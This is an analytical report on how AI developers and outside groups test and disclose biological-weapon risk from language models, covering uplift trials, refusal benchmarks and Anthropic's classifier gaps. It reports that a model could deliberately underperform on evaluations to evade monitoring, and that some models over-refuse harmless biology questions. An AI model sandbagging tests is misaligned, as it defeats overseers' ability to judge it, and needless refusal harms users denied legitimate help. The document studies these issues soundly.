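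More information is now public, but it is spread across more documents. To follow a single decision, a reader in late 2026 may need a model report, the report on an earlier model, a company-wide risk report and an outside tester's report. SecureBio, for example, published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2, 15 days after the model's release. Having to consult so many documents is a good argument for STREAM's rule that the model report itself must contain the evidence, even though the separate documents are useful.

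Both companies now also publish dated lists of corrections. Two days after releasing its June report, Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety for its part in the virology test and corrected several errors elsewhere. OpenAI revised scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. None of these corrections changed a biological result, but they show that figures in a system card can be wrong on the day of release, when most people read it, and that a company can find and admit the mistake.

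### Limits of judging a document

Even a well-reported test may not have been worth running. Ho and Berg thought that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark used by both Google and xAI, resembled a science quiz more than real work. Its creators meant it partly for research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The original ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its creators inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg also doubted the value of this test, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

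Published reports are poor evidence about results that a developer left out. Google's missing baselines turned out to make its model look more capable, so omitting them favoured the company, whatever the reason, but readers can't assume the same of other gaps. Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI might have run fewer tests, dropped some that had become too easy, or run them and not reported the results. The published text is consistent with all three explanations, and only the last would be a reason for suspicion.

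A low score can also mislead, even when the report discloses its confidence interval, baseline and elicitation settings, because a model can recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the newer model's slightly lower biology scores, though he offers no evidence that it held back on them. A developer could publish a misleadingly low score in good faith, and even a perfect grade under STREAM wouldn't reveal the mistake. To look for it, an investigator would need the model's transcripts, or access to the model and a different way of testing it.

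## What trials with human participants show, and what readers need to judge them

A benchmark tests a model by itself, but an attacker would be a person using a model. That person has to think of the right questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones. An uplift trial tests these steps too, but it involves many more design choices than a benchmark, and readers who don't know those choices can easily misread the result.

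### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whom the participants should represent. Amazon wanted people with a little scientific training for its trial, one of the largest so far. Its biology participants needed at least one college course in microbiology or a similar subject, but couldn't have finished a biology degree. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that they invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

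In a well-designed trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to use the model or to join a control group that has only the internet. This makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more talented or determined than the other. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the work without knowing who had the model.

The effect size is the difference between the groups. If 10% of the control group succeeds and 20% of the model group does, the uplift is ten percentage points, or twofold. A ratio can mislead readers who don't know the underlying rates, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is also twofold.

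Grading is expensive as well as recruitment. Amazon needed 67 experts, and each attack plan went through four to six reviews.

The first controlled trials date from 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. RAND asked 45 people, working in teams, to plan a biological attack, and the teams with a language model didn't score significantly better than the teams with only the internet. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 undergraduates, also found no statistically significant uplift. The models RAND used dated from the summer of 2023, so neither result is much evidence about current models.

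Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a published trial.

### The laboratory trial behind the 1.42-fold figure

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cites a study of 2025 models that found about 1.42-fold uplift. The figure comes from the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

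The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, although they may still have been trained to refuse some requests.

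Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of these covered the core steps of a process for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants also had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

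The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. This analysis estimates that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with a language model, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The estimated probability that language models help at all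 is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues state that they did this analysis after the fact, which calls for some caution because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more chances to find a pattern.

Some of the other results favoured the models more clearly. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, which was a significant difference. Whether the result on that task is significant therefore depends on whether the researchers count the people who dropped out. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models seem to have helped novices start the tasks and get further through them, but it isn't clear that they helped novices finish.

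Participants may not have used the models well. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

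The researchers are open about changes to their plan. They relaxed one requirement on the second day. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that supplied the models, helped pay for the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design.

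The trial shows why this kind of evidence is scarce. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 paid hours in total. The results appeared in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report that cites them came out on August 14 and covers the period to July 15, almost a year after the trial ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in the meantime, so the 1.42 figure comes from beginners using much older models.

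### Trials without a laboratory

A second trial from February 2026 found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

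The two trials used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain much of the gap between 1.42 and 4.16. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, because a model can supply most of the answer to a written question but can't do the physical work of a laboratory task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. In addition, one ratio measures the accuracy of answers, while the other measures the chance of completing a task.

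Only ten of the 57 participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial took the written and multiple-choice tests, which made up six of the eight sets. Those ten alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people is still a small sample. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people more skilled at using the models might have gained more.

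Developers' own trials often appear only in a model report. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its refusals removed, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt.

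The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. It reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but its written account omits the internet group's average and the size of the difference. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 is a real improvement in the written protocols, but every participant's protocol still had at least one critical failure, so an attempt would have failed unless the user could find and correct the remaining mistakes.

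The same report describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Anthropic mentions no control group. Graders could judge the plans' quality and compare them with plans from earlier models, but couldn't measure how well the biologists would have done without any model.

Amazon's trial is more rigorous in this respect. One group planned an attack with only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance as an improvement that was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's length, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological weapons met this test, so the trial didn't find material uplift for biology.

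Requiring both kinds of improvement protects against false alarms, but an attacker needs only one of them. A model that is very good at starting a plan and useless at revising one could therefore pass as harmless. This is a realistic possibility, because in at least one of the four fields the two effects were significant and in opposite directions.

The newest trial is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model. It compared ten novices using Beam with ten using another model, Kimi K3. The two groups' average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but the median in both was zero. If scores could not be negative, at least six of the ten people in each group scored zero, and the higher average came from four people at most. Readers given only the averages would have greatly overestimated the gap between the models.

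| Trial | Participants | Published | Missing or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Success rates in both groups, intervals, models available, pass marks and changes to them | Results for any single model, getting hold of materials, doing the steps as one continuous project |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Interval, models available, time limits, known lapses in procedure | Laboratory work, random assignment for the ten people who did most of the tests |
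| Anthropic, virus protocol | 28 biologists with PhDs in the three main groups | Group sizes, hours, averages for the model groups, threshold, removal of refusals | In the written account, the control group's average, how Anthropic recruited people and whether it assigned them at random |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 people with some training | Eligibility rules, group sizes, grading method, test for uplift | In the main text, the model's name, the hours allowed and whether refusals were on |

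### How one detail can change the conclusion

Anthropic also reports that in an earlier trial of the same task, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for people using the newer Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only these two numbers would probably conclude that the newer model was less useful to an attacker.

But the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three. An extra day gives people more time to rest and reconsider a plan that isn't working. If it prevented even one critical failure, the two models were about equally helpful. Mythos Preview users did better than the Opus 4.5 group despite having one day less, so the published gap of 1.3 failures may understate how much the models improved. Nobody knows how much the extra day helped, and with groups this small the differences could partly be chance.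 Anthropic mentions the change in a single sentence, without which readers could have misjudged both comparisons.

The participants' skill matters at least as much. Anthropic lists this trial among its tests for known weapons. The CB-1 threshold for those weapons concerns people with basic training, but the participants had PhDs. Beginners would presumably have made more mistakes, so the protocols are probably better than anything a beginner would write. The trial doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from the model, which could be more or less than a biologist gains. A reader who assumed the participants were novices would find the same scores far more alarming.

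Refusals could also have hidden the effect, as they can with benchmarks. The biologists might have done no better with the released model than the internet group, even if the model was capable of helping them.

### Whether the results estimate real-world risk

Nobody in these trials carried out an attack, and researchers disagree about what they can infer from the results about the chance of one. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the studies available by early 2025 and concluded that the evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They argue mainly that getting information is only one early stage of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill, and must then make and release the agent. A trial that tests only planning can't measure how much a model changes the chance of completing all the stages.

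They also complain that some of the studies say too little about their methods. For example, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the sample size or saying whether the result was statistically significant. This criticism is fair and easy to check against the documents, although four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers with a commercial interest in lighter testing requirements.

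The same uplift on single tasks can change the overall risk a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other stages of an attack. If an attack has five independent stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at every stage, each chance would rise to 71% and the overall chance to 18%, almost six times as high. But if one stage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the model didn't help with it, the overall chance would stay below 1 in 1,000 however much the model helped with the others. Hong and colleagues didn't find that the benefits multiplied across tasks. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical single task, but the interval is wide, from 0.69 to 2.35.

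*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a longer and more recent review, examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner worked for years at Signature Science, one of the organisations that helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. He praises the people in the field and isn't hostile to the tests. AI models' caution also hindered his own work. When he tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model refused because of the subject, and he had to do the checking himself.

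People who see the tests as early warnings reply that a developer doesn't need to know the probability of an attack before it adds safeguards. Anthropic gave this reason for the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. After better test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions for similar reasons, and it calls for more laboratory studies of uplift. A trial that settled the matter would take months, during which anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have access to it.

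Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by overestimating the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. A single case, chosen because the man succeeded, can't show how often such people fail, and making explosives is different from growing a virus.

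The laboratory trial offers better evidence on tacit knowledge, but it doesn't fully support either side. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only internet access succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a difference that didn't appear.

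Mowshowitz objects to the ratio itself. He isn't very worried by a figure like 1.42, since AI will speed up nearly all mental work. He worries about extreme acceleration and, above all, about people becoming able to do what they previously couldn't do at all. A ratio is a poor way to detect that. If nobody in a control group of 50 succeeds and two people in the model group do, the ratio is undefined and the difference isn't statistically significant, but a biosecurity expert would want to know about those two people.

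Peppin and colleagues are right that none of these trials yields a probability of attack. Amazon's comes closest to covering the whole chain. Its experts put the average chance that a biological plan made with the model would lead to the release of a weapon at 7%, but they were judging plans on paper, after the researchers had already supplied the agent, the target and the motive. This criticism doesn't undermine the early-warning argument, because a developer can reasonably add safeguards without knowing the probability of attack. The argument's weakness is that if developers treat a high score as a reason for safeguards and dismiss a low one as out of date, they would not accept any result as evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. Setting the test in advance, as Amazon did, partly solves this problem.

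### Publishing a result with its limits

A company could accurately report that novices with AI in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks slightly less often than novices without it, while a campaigner could accurately report that novices with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Readers can see that both accounts are incomplete only because Hong and colleagues published the rates, the intervals and the reasons the trial might have missed an effect.

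A developer can safely state how experienced the participants were, how it assigned them to groups, how long they had, which version of the model they used and whether the model's refusals were on. It can also give the results for both the model group and the control group, and say how much of the difference came from a few participants. No reporting standard includes all of these items, since STREAM covers only benchmarks.

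Readers need the same detail about tests run after a developer adds safeguards. When Amazon's model exceeded the thresholds for radiological weapons, the company trained it further, updated its content filters and tested it again. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but their main text gives no scores or number of participants for the second round, which covers the safer model.

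## What testing and incident reports after release have revealed

Developers run most of the tests described in a model report before releasing the model. After release, anyone with an account can question the model and record whether it answers. Customers use it in ways the developer didn't plan, the developer adjusts its safeguards, and sometimes those safeguards fail. Outsiders can measure some of this, but they learn about the rest only if the developer tells them.

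### Testing through the public product

SecureBio measures AI models' refusals with a benchmark called BioTIER. SecureBio doesn't need developers' permission to run it, because it uses the same access that customers have. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of review.

| Tier | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
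|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The few topics most likely to help someone cause a catastrophe | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

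When an ordinary user asks, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the two dangerous tiers and answer the other 144. SecureBio reports separate scores for the two groups because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to biologists.

SecureBio sends each prompt to the model ten times, each time as a single message without attempting a jailbreak. If the developer's system blocks the prompt, SecureBio records a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from different companies vote on whether the response contains the substance of what the user asked for. An answer with a warning still counts as an answer, while vague or loosely related information counts as a refusal.

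In spring 2026, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on dangerous and harmless prompts. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, and the most permissive refused 5.6%. Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

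These differences between models matter because someone refused by one model can try another. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one company's strictness protects only partially while capable, permissive models are available elsewhere.

SecureBio didn't grade the answers, and a weak model's answer may be wrong or useless, so the results could overstate the risk. But it also asked every question directly and only once per conversation, so a persistent user with a jailbreak might get more out of a model than the scores suggest.

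A public ranking by strictness also identifies the models with weak safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum advised against singling them out. SecureBio names the models but conceals some of the topics. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the highest-risk tier, which Marshall and colleagues identify only by a code. Developers can ask SecureBio about the theme, but an attacker learns only that a gap exists.

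BioTIER isn't completely independent of the companies it covers. Several AI firms helped pay for its development, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis. Developers can also get the prompts to test their own models, so SecureBio kept some back to detect whether models had been trained on the shared ones. It does the same with its private capability tests.

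### Safeguards that change after launch

While preparing the paper, SecureBio repeated the benchmark on four leading models on July 2, 2026, weeks after their first runs, and discovered almost by accident that three of the four scores had changed substantially. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that SecureBio therefore began running the benchmark regularly, and gives results from October 6 onwards.

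| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Little change |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Little change |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Little change |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight rise |
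| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Within a week, Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to answering about 82 of the same prompts. SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks by Anthropic's systems rather than fewer refusals by the model. The harmless tier deliberately includes many questions that sound dangerous, so the original 37% answer rate doesn't mean that most ordinary biology questions went unanswered. But a teacher or a vaccine researcher who gave up on the model in October might have found it useful in November.

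Grok 4.7's drop, about 34 of the 398 dangerous prompts, is harder to interpret because the score combines two tiers. The model might now answer more of the questions that SecureBio would allow verified researchers to ask or, much worse, more of those that SecureBio thinks nobody should get answers to.

These changes came after launch, so no launch-day report could have included them. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards that it described as similar to those on Fable 5.1. That description could have been accurate at release and still have misled someone who relied on it in November. An outdated report can also count against the developer. Anyone who judged Gemini 3.1 Pro in July by its first BioTIER score would have thought it much more permissive than it was.

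Developers sometimes announce such changes themselves. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had since retrained the classifier to let more harmless ones through. In its own tests, the update reduced the number of times the system passed a biology question to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement has no such figure for dangerous requests, only an assurance that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". Customers could therefore see how much more convenient the model had become but not whether it had become less safe, whereas BioTIER's paired scores cover both convenience and safety.

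### What a customer's account can't reach

SecureBio can tell whether a developer's system blocked a prompt or the model itself refused, but it can't see why the developer changed anything. It attributes Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement to a new or stricter layer of screening because the refusals shifted almost entirely from the model to the system. The inference is reasonable, but only Google could confirm it.

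Customers also cannot test a helpful-only version of the model. If the classifiers block nearly every dangerous prompt, the refusal score will be the same whether the underlying model is harmless or extremely capable.

Customers see only the safeguards on their own accounts. A developer may apply different ones to its staff, contractors and trusted partners, and testing the public product will not show whether those work. Outsiders also cannot see what other people ask the model. Anthropic's main disclosure of 2026 about its biological safeguards concerned a channel that outsiders cannot examine.

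### Eleven months without classifiers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its biological classifiers had screened none of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where a large group of contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic uses these ratings in training. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026.

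According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the users, but Anthropic now considers many of those checks inadequate.

The failure lasted so long partly because the setting that turned off the blocking, which was intended for internal use, also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outsiders would not have noticed either, because anyone running BioTIER through an ordinary account during those months would have encountered the same classifiers as customers.

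After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had written and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

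The review is fairly good evidence that nothing dramatic happened, but its strength depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed harmful content. If Sonnet 5 caught only half of the transcripts like those 62, roughly another 62 went unread. The random sample was also small. Finding no problems in a sample of 30 from the 378 transcripts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with problems in up to about 34 of the 378.

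The argument based on short conversations can also be disputed. Commenting on another passage about biological risk in the same Risk Report, Mowshowitz agrees that long use of a model is more dangerous than a single exchange. But he thinks one exchange could still help a great deal if the person lacked only one piece of knowledge. His objection is general, and he doesn't suggest that this happened here. He, too, thinks "low, but not negligible" reasonably describes the overall biological risk for now.

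The gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating. When the company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the classifiers were still off and it didn't know. It now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and says it should have rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low rather than very low. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls this revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

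Readers can't tell how large a change that is because, as Mowshowitz points out about the report's ratings in general, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". The correction is more informative about Anthropic's method, which was to assess its safeguards by considering the places where it expected them to matter. The company overlooked one with 50,000 people in it, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

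Anthropic had already learned of another failure on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks this included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report, but the access had been open for several weeks.

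### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can cite almost everything about the August report as evidence for their view. Anthropic found a serious failure that no outsider could have detected. It counted the people and conversations involved, explained the cause, published the results of its review and corrected its earlier rating, even though this was embarrassing. It also said it was disclosing such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

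Events in cybersecurity suggest that one company's disclosure can lead another to review its own evaluations. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure in its own tests, and found incidents going back to April. Casar's office treats this timing as a sign that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents.

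Mowshowitz mostly agrees with this view. He had been sceptical of the Risk Reports and says he was wrong. He thinks Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would admit to them all. The report made him moderately more positive about Anthropic, provided that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it". He is worried less by the mistake behind the classifier gap than by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect.

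His proviso is the basis of the opposite reading. The public learned about the gap because Anthropic chose to describe it, fifteen months after the gap opened and about four months after the classifiers began running on those platforms. Outsiders cannot tell what the company left out. It fully redacted another incident in the report, which concerned its models' behaviour rather than biology.

The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This silence is even harder to interpret, because the rivals may have had no such gap, may not have looked for one, or may have found one and not disclosed it. Under a voluntary system, a company that looks for gaps and discloses them appears the most careless, which gives the others a reason not to look or disclose.

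Each reading is right about a different part of the delay. Anthropic didn't know about the gap from May 2025 to April 2026, so a duty to disclose it would have made no difference in those eleven months. The gap might have been found sooner if Anthropic had been required to check that its safeguards worked on every channel, or if an outsider had been allowed to test them.

From April to August, unlike in the earlier period, Anthropic could choose whether to disclose the weakness. Secrecy is easy to justify while a weakness is still open, but this one had been closed. Some delay was still reasonable, because it takes time to search 133 million exchanges and look for similar faults elsewhere. But anyone who consulted the February report in June was still reading a rating that Anthropic would later withdraw, and Anthropic could have published a short notice that the rating was under review without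 helping attackers.

In June, Anthropic proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that governments should require developers to disclose results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis". A report every six months falls slightly short of that. Voluntary disclosure is easier to defend as one company's good conduct than as a policy, because it depends on each company being willing to embarrass itself, and incident-reporting laws exist to cover companies that are unwilling.

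### The September 2026 misuse report

Less than a month later, Anthropic published evidence of what some of its customers had been trying to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), dated September 10, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but one section presents five cases that Anthropic thinks could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company believes it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

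| What the user was working on | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute | Blocked the requests, which led to the investigation |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| A grant application about how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Let it through, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
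| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Mostly let it through |

News coverage gave a more reassuring impression, with the word "blocked" in the headlines of both the New York Times (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and CNN (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic banned the accounts it detected, but in most cases the users had already received help. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the researchers reached Claude through a service whose operators were back within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit material from the same research.

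Anthropic says the classifiers behaved as intended in the toxin cases. It had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and the users in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. That is a fair defence, but it means the classifiers leave a large area uncovered. Refusal scores wouldn't reveal this gap, because a test with one question per conversation can't show a scientist's whole project.

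The first case supports one of Marshall and colleagues' conclusions in BioTIER, that users would take refused questions to more permissive models. Anthropic found that the service's developer had set it up to do this automatically. SecureBio could show that this was possible, but only a company with access to the traffic could find someone doing it.

The cases are weaker evidence about how much AI helps. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis, planning and writing, because the models were old and limited. There was no comparison group, so that judgment is an informed opinion, not a measurement of uplift. Anthropic doesn't present the cases as proof that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer, and it doesn't say that any of the scientists meant harm.

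Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips describes these as efforts with potentially concerning activity. Anthropic describes them more mildly, saying that most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable potential for misuse. It doesn't say how many had that potential.

### Who could check it

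Anthropic says it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific biological agents and techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This is a good reason to omit names, and it differs from the usual worry about helping attackers. Anthropic was less consistent in withholding biological details, since the report names some of the viruses and describes the aims of the research.

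Without the names, readers can't find the grant applications, ask the laboratories for their side or judge whether Anthropic has mistaken routine virology for something sinister. Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other affected AI companies. They could compare the account with their own records, but they haven't told the public whether it is accurate.

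Volz writes that two outside experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases provided real-world support for fears that people were covertly using AI to build pathogens.

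Neither expert's published comments describe examining the conversations behind the report, so their endorsements add their reputations to Anthropic's account but no evidence. Weber's remark also goes further than Anthropic does. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, told Volz that they don't know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised".

Sceptics have reasons to want more. According to WDBO, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. The timing proves nothing, since the investigations had gone on for months. But parts of the report do favour the company. It portrays Anthropic as vigilant and concludes that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to verified users, and Anthropic sells that kind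 of access. Other parts count against a purely promotional motive, especially the admissions that a banned operator came back and that Opus 5 wrote a whole application unhindered.

In Common Dreams, Casar objected that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Readers also have to rely on those companies to describe what they blocked. Anthropic could reduce that dependence without naming any laboratory by letting an independent biologist read the conversations in all five cases and state publicly whether they support its account.

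## Outside reviewers with confidential access

A developer that can't publish its evidence can still show it to a few outsiders who promise to keep the details secret. The reviewers read the withheld material, question the staff and publish their own conclusions. An attestation uses this kind of review to confirm a single test detail, whereas reviewers of a whole risk report must judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

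Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators "deep access" and has them share evidence and conclusions. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so it matters a lot what the reviewers can see and are free to publish.

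### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It was the fifth edition that year, so a later one may change the details. Anthropic lists four grounds for removing material from the public version of a Risk Report:

- **Legal compliance**, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts.
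- **Intellectual property**, including details of how it trains its models.
- **Public safety**, if someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy** of individuals.

The list isn't exhaustive, and Anthropic warns that the reason it gives for a redaction will often be "very high-level". One entry in the table of contents of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

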